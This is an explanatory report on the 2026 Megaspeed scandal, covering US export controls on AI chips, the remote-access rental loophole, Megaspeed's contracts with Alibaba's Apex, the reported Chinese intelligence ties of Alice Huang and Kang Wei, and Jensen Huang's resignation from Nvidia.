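# The Megaspeed scandal, Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia, and the US rule on remote access to AI chips (November 2026)

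## Export controls on AI chips and the renting of computing power abroad

The Megaspeed scandal broke in the United States in late October 2026. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, using chips from Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market for artificial intelligence hardware. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence operative, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with her. (The two are not related.) Jensen Huang resigned two weeks later, and within days the US Commerce Department released a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips in data centers outside China. NPR, in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology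 amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), said it had not independently verified the claims about the relationship and the suspected spying. Megaspeed told NPR that it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and had hired outside lawyers to investigate.

Much of the affair depends on a gap in American export law. For years the law governed where AI chips could go and who could own them, but mostly did not cover remote access, which means using chips in a distant data center over a network, usually by renting them.

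### Why AI developers need so many chips

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training the model means repeatedly adjusting those numbers using a huge body of text and other data. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can run in parallel, which AI chips do well. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers at its peak, and sustains perhaps 40 percent of that in training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a scale that the largest models had reached by 2025, would take a single H100 about 8,000 years, while 50,000 of them would finish in two months. Running the finished model for millions of users also takes large numbers of chips.

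Nvidia's lead comes partly from its hardware, including the fast links that let thousands of chips work as one machine, and partly from its software. Developers have for years written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another company's chips means adapting and retesting those programs. The research firm Rhodium Group pointed out in *All In* that even with software to rival CUDA, Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads would still need advanced foreign factories, such as those of Taiwan's TSMC, to make their chips. Nvidia, which designs its chips in the United States, also relies on TSMC to make them in Taiwan.

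### How the export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. Its Export Administration Regulations also apply abroad. They cover the "reexport" of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, the "transfer" of an item to a new user or use within one country, and many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and sold in Singapore therefore remains under US rules.

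The basic tool of export control is the license, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given place, user or use. A license requirement differs from a ban because BIS decides applications under a published review policy, which it can loosen or tighten while the requirement stays in place. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a payment to the US government. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) described the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. In January 2026 BIS issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau.

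Whether a shipment needs a license depends first on the item. BIS brought AI chips under control in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule on advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making chips. (The chips and the servers built from them are called advanced computing items below.) The rule drew its line by performance. It caught a chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and that also reached a processing score of 4,800. BIS now calls this score total processing performance, or TPP. Put simply:

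TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. The H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower links, which the rule did not cover. In October 2023 BIS issued a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the link-speed test with a density test. Density is the score divided by the chip's area, and the test was meant to stop buyers from getting round the limit by combining many small chips.

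The controls were meant to "choke off China's access to the future of AI" and high-performance computing, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Their success is debatable. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* found that they had made limited progress toward that goal and, as a clear side effect, had sped up China's push to make advanced chips at home.

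The controls also depend on destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the important one here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the group includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. BIS usually names Macau alongside the group. Singapore and Malaysia are not in it, and until November 2026 companies there could in practice buy Nvidia's chips without a license.

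A Chinese company could not use that opening simply by founding a subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS explains in the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that a license was already required to send advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS can also restrict particular firms by placing them on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and persons to whom no one may send controlled items without a license. In December 2024 it added 140 entities from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

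Last, an end-use control requires a license because of what the buyer will do with the item, whatever country it goes to. The October 2022 rule had end-use controls for supercomputers and chip factories, and the November 2026 rule creates one for data centers that serve Chinese customers.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

Suppose a company in Malaysia, with no Chinese parent and not on the Entity List, orders several thousand Nvidia chips in 2025. The sale needs no license. The company installs the chips in its own data center and rents them to an AI developer in China, perhaps by the hour or as a whole cluster reserved for months. Engineers in China send their code and training data over the network, the chips in Malaysia train the model, and the developer downloads the finished weights without ever receiving a chip.

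BIS had long held that renting computing power to customers abroad was not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS considered it an export when hardware left the country, or when someone abroad received software, including by download. A foreign customer who ran a program on an American server therefore received no export, provided they could not download the program or obtain its code, its license key or any controlled technology.

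BIS adopted this view more than thirteen years before it controlled any chip for its use in AI. Once the October 2022 controls were in force, it meant that a Chinese developer could rent computing power abroad from chips it could not buy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* listed "third-party computing" among the parts of the semiconductor supply chain that remained open to China, and Latham & Watkins referred to a perceived "cloud loophole" in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican whose bill on the subject passed the House in January 2026, told Congress that remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

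The seriousness of the gap depends on the purpose of the controls. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers short of computing power, rental defeats it about as well as a sale would, for as long as the contract runs. BIS now makes a similar argument, writing in the new rule that access to enough computing power can support military and intelligence work, including cyber-espionage. If the aim is to keep the hardware itself out of China, rental does not undermine it. Rental also arguably leaves the United States some leverage, because the owner can end the contract and Washington can put pressure on the owner. Neither can control a chip in a Chinese data center.

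Smuggling puts the chips themselves in China. Chips that needed no license to enter Malaysia still need one to go on to China, so anyone who sends them there without a license breaks US law, even if the first sale was legal. Moving a controlled item to a user or country for which it was not licensed is called diversion, and smuggling is deliberate diversion. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, US enforcement officials acknowledged that smugglers were moving advanced American AI chips overseas (Lokmat Times, *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*, 2026).

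Megaspeed sells computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia, which needed no license under BIS's old reading of the rules. The company is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal. The Commerce and Justice departments described a criminal investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on 16 November, ABC News reported, but referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

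Past rentals may be less clearly lawful than they seem. In the new rule, BIS made several assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers remotely. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". Lawyers may yet argue over contracts that both sides thought were permitted when they signed them.

### An interim final rule about "super intelligence"

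BIS issued the November 2026 rule as an interim final rule. A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects public comments, and only then issues a final version. An interim final rule takes legal effect before the agency has considered any comments, though the agency may revise it afterward. The November 2026 rule is already in force, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment on it. BIS also used this form for the chip controls of October 2022 and their update in October 2023, so its use here is weak evidence that anyone acted in haste.

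In its November rule, BIS calls AI chips "advanced Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", and readers can substitute "AI" for the new term throughout. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the order gives the new term the definition that US law already had for AI, and that it exempts old rules. Researchers and AI companies typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

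### Four dates and a question

The events that put this technical corner of trade law on front pages took three weeks:

- **29 October 2026:** The New York Times published its report on Jensen Huang, Alice Huang and the suspicions of US intelligence officials.
- **12 November:** Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia.
- **16 November:** BIS released the remote access rule. (Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), bears the date 15 November, but news reports and law firms agree on Monday the 16th.)
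- **19 November:** The rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and took effect.

The scandal may have caused the rule, or it may only have sped up the release of a rule already in preparation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, published by the trade outlet Nextgov, called the rule "the first policy response to the scandal", and NPR noted that the Trump administration had resisted further regulation of this kind before the scandal. However, The Information had reported before the release, in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, that the rule was nearly ready. The term "long-awaited" also suggests that officials had been considering it for more than the previous eighteen days, since before the scandal.

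## How Megaspeed obtained Nvidia chips and sold their use

Megaspeed is one of Southeast Asia's "neoclouds", young companies that fill rented data center space with AI chips and sell remote access to them. Many neoclouds serve Chinese clients, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023. It later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

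### A Singapore company with two listed officers

According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters story based on business filings, Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Bloomberg instead writes that Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, and that Nvidia approved it within four days. Megaspeed's website describes the firm as an Nvidia Cloud Partner, so the approval was probably entry to a partner program and not permission for a particular sale, but four days is still a short time to examine a new customer.

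Megaspeed's registered office is in the Ocean Financial Centre, an office tower in Singapore. Its sole owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023. Filings list the same two Singapore citizens as director and company secretary of both firms. Reuters traces the ownership no further than Swiftdata. The ownership matters because Megaspeed would have needed a license for every advanced chip it bought if its ultimate parent were Chinese.

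The filings also show that the company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million, with a loss after tax of $20 million. Yet the company spent only $844,555 on investing activities in 2024, the category that normally includes cash spent on equipment, so someone else's money, or credit, probably paid for most of the growth.

### Alice Huang and Kang Wei

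Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, is a Hong Kong resident. According to media accounts cited by Reuters, she left the post of managing director in late 2023, after eight months. But *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes her as chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" of the company during an investigation that began in February 2025. The ministry also says she knowingly gave police inaccurate information to downplay her role.

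Megaspeed says that Alice Huang officially left on 30 August 2025 and has had no role since (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). That may well be right, but she seems to have run the company for a time when the register listed other people, so official dates are weak evidence of who was in charge.

Morales (2026), in *How Shanghai fund manager Kang Wei introduced his wife Alice Huang*, says her business partner, Kang Wei, put her in contact with Jensen Huang. That title calls her Kang's wife, but the New York Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026) says only that people often introduced him as her husband. Kang is not one of Megaspeed's two listed officers. Apart from the pair's alleged contacts with Chinese intelligence, US officials are investigating their part in a network of Southeast Asian companies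 that includes Megaspeed. Morales's headline says Kang built a "smuggling operation", but no court has found that he did. Neither Kang nor Alice Huang responded to the Times.

Nvidia's dealings with Alice Huang apparently began before Megaspeed had its present name. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang months before US chip curbs*, relays a report by The Information that Nvidia staff introduced her to the Chinese technology company Alibaba in 2022. The Information's headline described this as a "workaround" for export controls. If the introduction came months before the controls, there were none yet to work around, although the companies may have expected them. The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Right-Hand Man Oversaw Chip Customers* adds that she was among the major customers who could turn to Jay Puri, then Nvidia's sales chief, which would make her a regular customer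 of the sales organization, whatever her relationship with the chief executive.

### From server maker to data center to Alibaba

The most detailed evidence of what Megaspeed bought and sold comes from internal records of 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025. Reuters reviewed the records and published its findings on 1 December 2026 in two stories, AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The approvals total about US$13.3 billion. AsiaOne's headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars.

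In the typical arrangement, a server maker builds Nvidia's chips into servers. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, orders the servers for data centers where it rents space, and a customer pays for the computing power. Speedmatrix placed some of its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership ties to Inspur, the Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023. Neither Aivres nor Inspur responded to Reuters. These are the largest Aivres orders in the records (the unit prices are simple division):

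| Equipment | Quantity | Value | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 "computing modules" (July 2025) | 249 | $804 million, plus $136 million for components | $3.2 million, or $3.8 million with components |
| H100 servers | 2,362 | $578 million | $245,000 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | $547 million | $243,000 |
| H100 servers | 1,088 | $265 million | $244,000 |
| H200 servers | 818 | about $199 million | $243,000 |

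An H100 or H200 server normally holds eight chips, so these orders cover about 52,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. The GB300 belongs to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. Judging by its $3.2 million price, a GB300 "module" is probably a full rack of 72 chips, so the GB300 orders would add about 18,000 chips. Megaspeed's Singapore entity also agreed to pay $42 million for 166 units of the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

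Most of the known sites are in Malaysia:

- **YTL DC South:** 96 megawatts for seven years, in an $897 million agreement of May 2025 that required a $300 million bank guarantee.
- **Computility Technology:** a proposed $781 million deal of August 2025 for a 100-megawatt facility, due in two phases during 2026.
- **Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science:** leases worth $122 million, $66 million and $53 million.
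- **DayOne:** 18 megawatts, according to Bloomberg's sources. Malaysiakini reports that DayOne is moving to end the contract, having begun to contact lenders on 24 November, the day after the US blacklisted Megaspeed and Speedmatrix.

An H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 18 megawatts could power at most about 1,800. Outside Malaysia, Megaspeed's Thai unit planned to install 85 racks of GB200 servers, also from the Blackwell generation, in a Bangkok data center in April 2025. An Indonesian project covered 625 systems for about $340 million.

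One customer, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears repeatedly in the records. Because its ultimate parent is Chinese, Apex needed a license to buy the chips but not to pay Megaspeed for their use. In late 2024 it signed monthly service agreements of about $14 million to $16 million each. Two March 2025 entries for amendments to an agreement that runs to March 2028 list a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Reuters calls the second sum a deposit in one story and an order in the other.

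Some of Apex's contracts match Speedmatrix's purchases so closely that they probably concern the same machines. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and Apex signed a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules. The entries about Apex also include a $1.1 billion supplement for 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations a second), due by 28 February 2026. Dividing that capacity among the 249 GB300 modules gives exactly 180 petaflops each, which is Nvidia's rating for a 72-chip GB300 rack working on 16-bit numbers. If the supplement covers those modules, Megaspeed would have spent $940 million on equipment that it expected to bring in $1.1 billion. Reuters does not draw these connections, and it could not establish which transactions the parties completed.

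The deposits may also explain how such a young company could afford the equipment. Both March 2025 sums work out to about $3.45 million per system, close to what Speedmatrix paid for a GB300 rack, so Apex apparently deposited roughly the full price of the hardware in advance. Reuters had earlier reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion up front to Megaspeed and other providers in the region.

This makes the arrangement look less like ordinary cloud rental, where the provider buys the machines and risks not finding customers. The difference could also matter legally, because US rules from 2023 tried to curb shipments of restricted chips that others acquired on behalf of Chinese firms. Megaspeed could argue that a refundable deposit is not a purchase and that Apex never owned a server. Customers in many industries pay in advance to reserve scarce capacity.

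### $2 billion, $7.5 billion and $13.3 billion

Press estimates of Megaspeed's trade in chips vary by a factor of more than six, mainly because they count different things.

The figure usually given in 2025 was $2 billion, which Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* describes as the value of the Nvidia chips that Megaspeed was accused of smuggling. Purchases of that size would be unsurprising for a company that already had $3 billion in assets at the end of 2024. But nearly all of those chips would have to have gone to China for the figure to be right as an estimate of smuggling, and the contracts with Apex suggest that many stayed in Southeast Asia.

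The Information's November 2026 article *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* put the total at "at least $7.5 billion". This total covers more companies over a longer time. Tom's Hardware says that The Information described a "labyrinth" of firms around Shanghai Century Litong, with connections to Megaspeed, and that the total was 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s. That comes to about $31,000 a chip, almost the same as in Megaspeed's internal records, so the price is plausible. The quantity is harder to confirm because the large Aivres orders account for only about 70,000 chips, even including the GB300s.

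The largest figure, Reuters' $13.3 billion, is the total of 110 entries, which include deposits, loans, leases, amendments and agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. When Speedmatrix buys a server and Apex pays to use it, the total can include the same server twice. The Straits Times warns that the amounts overlap and are not all completed deals or revenue. The value of the chips that Megaspeed received could therefore be far lower.

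The phrase "sales to China" in The Information's headline could mean that chips crossed the border, or that Chinese companies paid for chips that stayed in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware took the first reading and wrote that Alice Huang helped move the chips "into China". The New York Times reported that some of Megaspeed's chips went to data centers in Southeast Asia that served companies like Alibaba, and that officials suspect smugglers took others to China. Only chips smuggled to China would count as diverted, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of their number.

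### Evidence of rental, and evidence of smuggling

The evidence that Megaspeed provided computing power to a Chinese company is strong. Reuters saw contracts that named the parties, quantities and terms, and the Times' sources independently mention Alibaba. But AsiaOne reports that the documents do not identify the end users of the computing power or show whether Chinese firms accessed it remotely. Apex could in principle have used it for Alibaba's business outside China. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about the records. When the US blacklisted Apex as well on 23 November, Alibaba disputed the decision and said that Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

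The public evidence of smuggling is thinner. The Times' sources, who have knowledge of intelligence reports, say that US intelligence holds shipping records showing the roles of Alice Huang and Kang Wei in the network of companies, which officials connect with "possible" smuggling. The sources do not say whether the records trace any particular server into China, and the documents are not public.

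Bloomberg reported on 28 November that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. This is the most direct sign that restricted hardware reached a site in China linked to her. It does not by itself implicate Megaspeed, because the firms could have obtained the chips from another supplier. The internal records that Reuters reviewed do not show any hardware reaching China, but a smuggling company would have had good reason to keep such shipments out of its contract approvals.

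Electricity use is another rough check on the number of chips. Running 240,000 H100 or H200 chips takes about 300 megawatts. The Malaysian sites whose capacity is public total 214 megawatts, 100 of which were still only proposed in August 2025. On these numbers, Megaspeed's known sites could not have housed all the chips that The Information attributed to the wider network. But the capacity of several leases is not public, and other companies in the network may have had their own data centers, so the shortfall is at most a reason to ask where the rest of the chips went.

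### What Nvidia and Megaspeed say

Nvidia has said little about how it checked Megaspeed. A spokesperson told Reuters that its policy was to comply with export controls, "strictly following the Commerce Department and Treasury sanctions lists and prohibited end users". Checking names against lists would not have flagged Megaspeed, which the Commerce Department added to its Entity List only on 23 November 2026. It also would not show where a server went after delivery. Nvidia also said it was cooperating with congressional investigations and had answered Washington's request for documents about Megaspeed.

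According to Constantin, Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed in 2025. Megaspeed bought many of its servers from Aivres, so the effect would have depended on whether server makers also stopped supplying Megaspeed. In December 2026 Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it. Speedmatrix had placed its GB300 order with Aivres more than a year earlier.

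Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement on 15 November 2026, it said that its business was lawful, that no verifiable evidence supported the allegations, and that its controls follow all laws, including US export rules. It also announced an inquiry by outside lawyers but has not published any findings. It did not respond to Reuters' questions about the internal records.

### The investigations in Singapore and Malaysia

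US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Singapore and Malaysia do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so they are looking only for breaches of their own laws, such as false declarations about where servers were going.

Singapore's police and customs service opened their investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that they acted without a request from any other country, and that the suspected offenses concern false declarations in the purchase of servers. Companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police could not determine from records in Singapore whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the declarations, so they sought information abroad, including about the American server supplier Supermicro. The ministry says that Supermicro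 gave limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI produced little.

On 24 June 2025, BIS officials visited Megaspeed for a post-shipment verification, a check on whether exported goods are where they should be. Alice Huang was present. The ministry says that the check was voluntary and that Singapore had not known of US interest in her or the company before then. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and kept her passport. The ministry does not give the result of the check.

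In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed any offense relating to the declarations. They gave her a stern warning over the inaccurate information, returned her passport on 26 February and barred her from coming back. She left that day. The ministry also says that Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, so its decision not to prosecute has no bearing on American suspicions about spying.

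Singapore is investigating Megaspeed and six people. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on 24 November 2026 that the inquiry was still open, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). None of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began, which may help explain its slow progress. Singapore has charged four people and four companies with offenses that include fraud in server purchases, but Reuters describes the case against the four people as unrelated to Megaspeed.

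Malaysia appears to be at an earlier stage. On 13 November its trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that its visits to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine. The ministry and the customs department are checking whether the two companies sent imported chips on to other countries, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, and has required one to export high-performance American chips only since July 2025. A shipment to China before then could have broken US law without breaking Malaysia's permit rule.

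A deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament on 19 November that Malaysia would conduct its own review of chips routed through the country (Alhadjri and Zain 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The same article links to a report that Malaysian police have been investigating alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025. Neither the police nor the trade ministry has announced a finding against Speedmatrix.

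## What US intelligence reportedly found, and what is disputed

While US officials tried to trace Megaspeed's chips, intelligence agencies were watching Alice Huang, who had run the company. Their reports on her are classified, and most of what the public knows about them comes from anonymous officials who spoke to The New York Times. News coverage often treats three separate claims as one: that she had contacts with Chinese intelligence, that she obtained secrets from Jensen Huang, and that she influenced his lobbying on chip exports. The reported evidence of contacts is substantial. Far less has been made public about whether she obtained secrets, and no public evidence shows that she influenced his lobbying.

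### A smuggling inquiry that led to Nvidia's chief executive

According to *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), ChinaTechNews' summary of the Times' 29 October report, officials were examining whether Alice Huang had steered Nvidia chips to China, and surveillance of her revealed a close relationship with Jensen Huang. The officials concluded that she was an intelligence asset who sent information to Beijing. The New York Times later specified that the surveillance was electronic and targeted her, but also picked up Jensen Huang. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection, because when they monitor a foreigner they also record the Americans who talk to that person, whether or not they suspect them of anything.

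An intelligence officer works for a spy agency, while an asset is an outsider who supplies it with information or other help. Some assets do it for money, some do it under pressure, and some barely know whom they are helping. "Asset" could fit a trained agent sent to get close to Jensen Huang, or a businesswoman who answered questions when an official called. The Times soon used a stronger word, reporting on 6 November that she "was a spy for China's Ministry of State Security", the country's main civilian intelligence agency (quoted in Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang*, 2026).

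Many outlets repeated these reports, which makes the allegation look better corroborated than it is. For example, *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 2026) relayed the Times story of 6 November. Three House committee chairmen who asked Jensen Huang for a closed-door briefing on 5 November described her as "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang*, 2026). That phrase refers to press reports and does not officially confirm the allegation.

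### More than a year of contact with a Chinese officer

The New York Times published the most specific allegation on 22 November. Multiple people with knowledge of US intelligence reports told the paper that Alice Huang was in touch with an officer of the Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. For at least part of that time she was in a relationship with Jensen Huang. The Times had also reported that she and her family had connections to Chinese defense contractors. Those connections might explain an intelligence agency's interest in her, but they do not show that she worked for it.

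The reported contacts continued for about a year after Alice Huang officially left Megaspeed. Either she still had a role in the business, or the officer was interested in something other than her job, possibly Jensen Huang. Singapore's police held her passport for eight months of that period, so she presumably met the officer in Singapore or communicated remotely.

Megaspeed grew rapidly in 2024, before the earliest contact the sources describe. If the contacts began in spring 2025, they cannot explain that growth. But US officials are still trying to determine how long she worked with Chinese intelligence, and evidence of earlier contacts may still emerge.

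China has rejected the spying allegations as baseless, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump knew about China spying on Nvidia before Beijing trip*. Alice Huang and the Chinese Embassy in Washington did not respond when the Times asked for comment on 22 November.

Some Americans with access to classified information also have doubts. Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, who will probably chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, was unsure whether Alice Huang was a Chinese spy after a classified briefing in the week of 9 November, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Top Intel Dem Unsure if Alice Huang Is a Chinese Spy* (2026). Himes is a Democrat with little reason to protect the Trump administration, so his uncertainty carries some weight, although he expressed it before the Times described the contacts with the ministry's officer. President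 Trump has also questioned the spying claim, but he had a political stake in the answer.

Geraghty (2026), in *Enough With the Implausible ‘Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy’ Spin*, an opinion piece for National Review, dismisses such doubts. The piece highlights a remark by CIA director John Ratcliffe that China requires all its nationals to share information with its intelligence services. This is weak evidence about Alice Huang because it applies equally to more than a billion other people. But it suggests that the argument over the word "spy" may matter less than it seems. If the ministry could demand whatever she knew, her access to Jensen Huang was a security problem whether or not anyone had formally recruited her.

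### Kang Wei as the "more significant figure"

The Times also reported on 22 November that US agencies had gathered evidence that Kang Wei, Alice Huang's business partner, worked with the same ministry. Two days later, officials from the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told congressional staff that Kang was "a more significant figure" than Alice Huang, according to a Times report relayed in Raw Story's *Secret briefing reveals 'more significant figure' in Trump ally's spy scandal* (2026). They said he had been an asset of the ministry "at least at times" and had more significant contacts with it than she did. Kang did not respond to the Times' request for comment on 22 November.

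The officials told the staff that they had no evidence that the ministry directed Alice Huang to start the relationship with Jensen Huang, but they did not dispute that she sent intelligence back once it was under way. A spy agency can exploit a relationship it did not arrange. Still, the lack of evidence makes the popular story of a planned seduction harder to support. The New York Times had written that US officials believed Jensen Huang was the target of an intelligence operation, and an Nvidia board committee is still investigating whether he was, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026).

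Morales wrote that Kang first put Alice Huang in contact with Jensen Huang. If Kang was already working for the ministry then, the introduction could have served the ministry's purposes without her knowing. But nobody has publicly said when his alleged work for it began, so this is only a possibility.

The briefing was incomplete. Raw Story adds that the staff did not hear the most sensitive intelligence on Alice Huang. The officials also left out a highly classified memo of 30 March 2026 about her relationship with Jensen Huang and her connections to Chinese intelligence. They spoke one day after Trump announced that Jensen Huang posed no threat to national security, which gave them a reason to prefer a mild account. Still, their account is the closest thing to a public official assessment, and it is more tentative than the headlines. They said they "still do not fully understand" Alice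 Huang's role, according to the Times passage in Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026).

### What officials told President Trump

If the Times' sources are right, President Trump heard about the relationship at least twice before the public did. NPR, citing the Times' first report, dates the first briefing to October 2025. The Jerusalem Post, citing a Times report of 10 November, dates the second to May 2026, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing. Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, had helped prepare a classified document on the matter, which senior officials received before the trip. This document was probably the memo of 30 March.

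Officials with direct knowledge of the briefings told The New York Times that Trump downplayed the concerns both times and made clear he did not want to intervene. They said he regarded Jensen Huang as a valuable ally and Nvidia as essential to the economy and the stock market. In its first report, the Times also described him as wary of further complicating trade with China.

Trump's public actions are consistent with this account, but he might have done the same things if he had heard nothing about Alice Huang. In December 2025, two months after the reported first briefing, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. In May 2026 he invited Jensen Huang to Beijing, although the original list of executives had not included him. On 8 October 2026, three weeks before the story broke, he presented Jensen Huang with the National Medal of Science.

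At a press conference on 9 November, a reporter asked Trump whether he had known of the suspicious ties during the May visit. He replied, "No, I hadn't heard about it then." The Times published its account of the May briefing the next day. The House and Senate intelligence committees have asked to see the memo, which could show what the administration knew by the end of March but not, by itself, what anyone told the president in person. The White House did not respond to the Times on 22 November.

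### The warning Jensen Huang never received

US officials who believe that a foreign intelligence service is targeting someone can warn that person about the suspected contact in a "defensive briefing". The Times reported that administration officials never gave Jensen Huang one. He told two House committees the same in a statement on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang tells Congress he never gave secrets* (2026). Since both sides agree on this, it is among the best-established facts in the affair.

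Officials may have stayed silent because a warning could have reached Alice Huang and revealed that American agencies were watching her. Trump's reported wish to stay out of the matter may also have discouraged them from acting. If the October 2025 date is right, the government went about a year without warning the head of the world's leading AI chip company.

The lack of a warning supports Jensen Huang's defense. In his House statement, he said that during the affair he "did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy". Trump says he asked him directly, got the same answer and believed him. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang again said that officials had never warned him, and added that he had never reported the affair (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*).

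His earlier statements make his word less persuasive. The New York Times reports that he first described the relationship as normal interactions with a business customer, and acknowledged an affair only after the report of 29 October. He had also denied anything improper to Nvidia's board, according to a Wired report cited by Newsroom America. People conceal affairs for many reasons unrelated to spying, so this shows little more than that he was not candid about the relationship.

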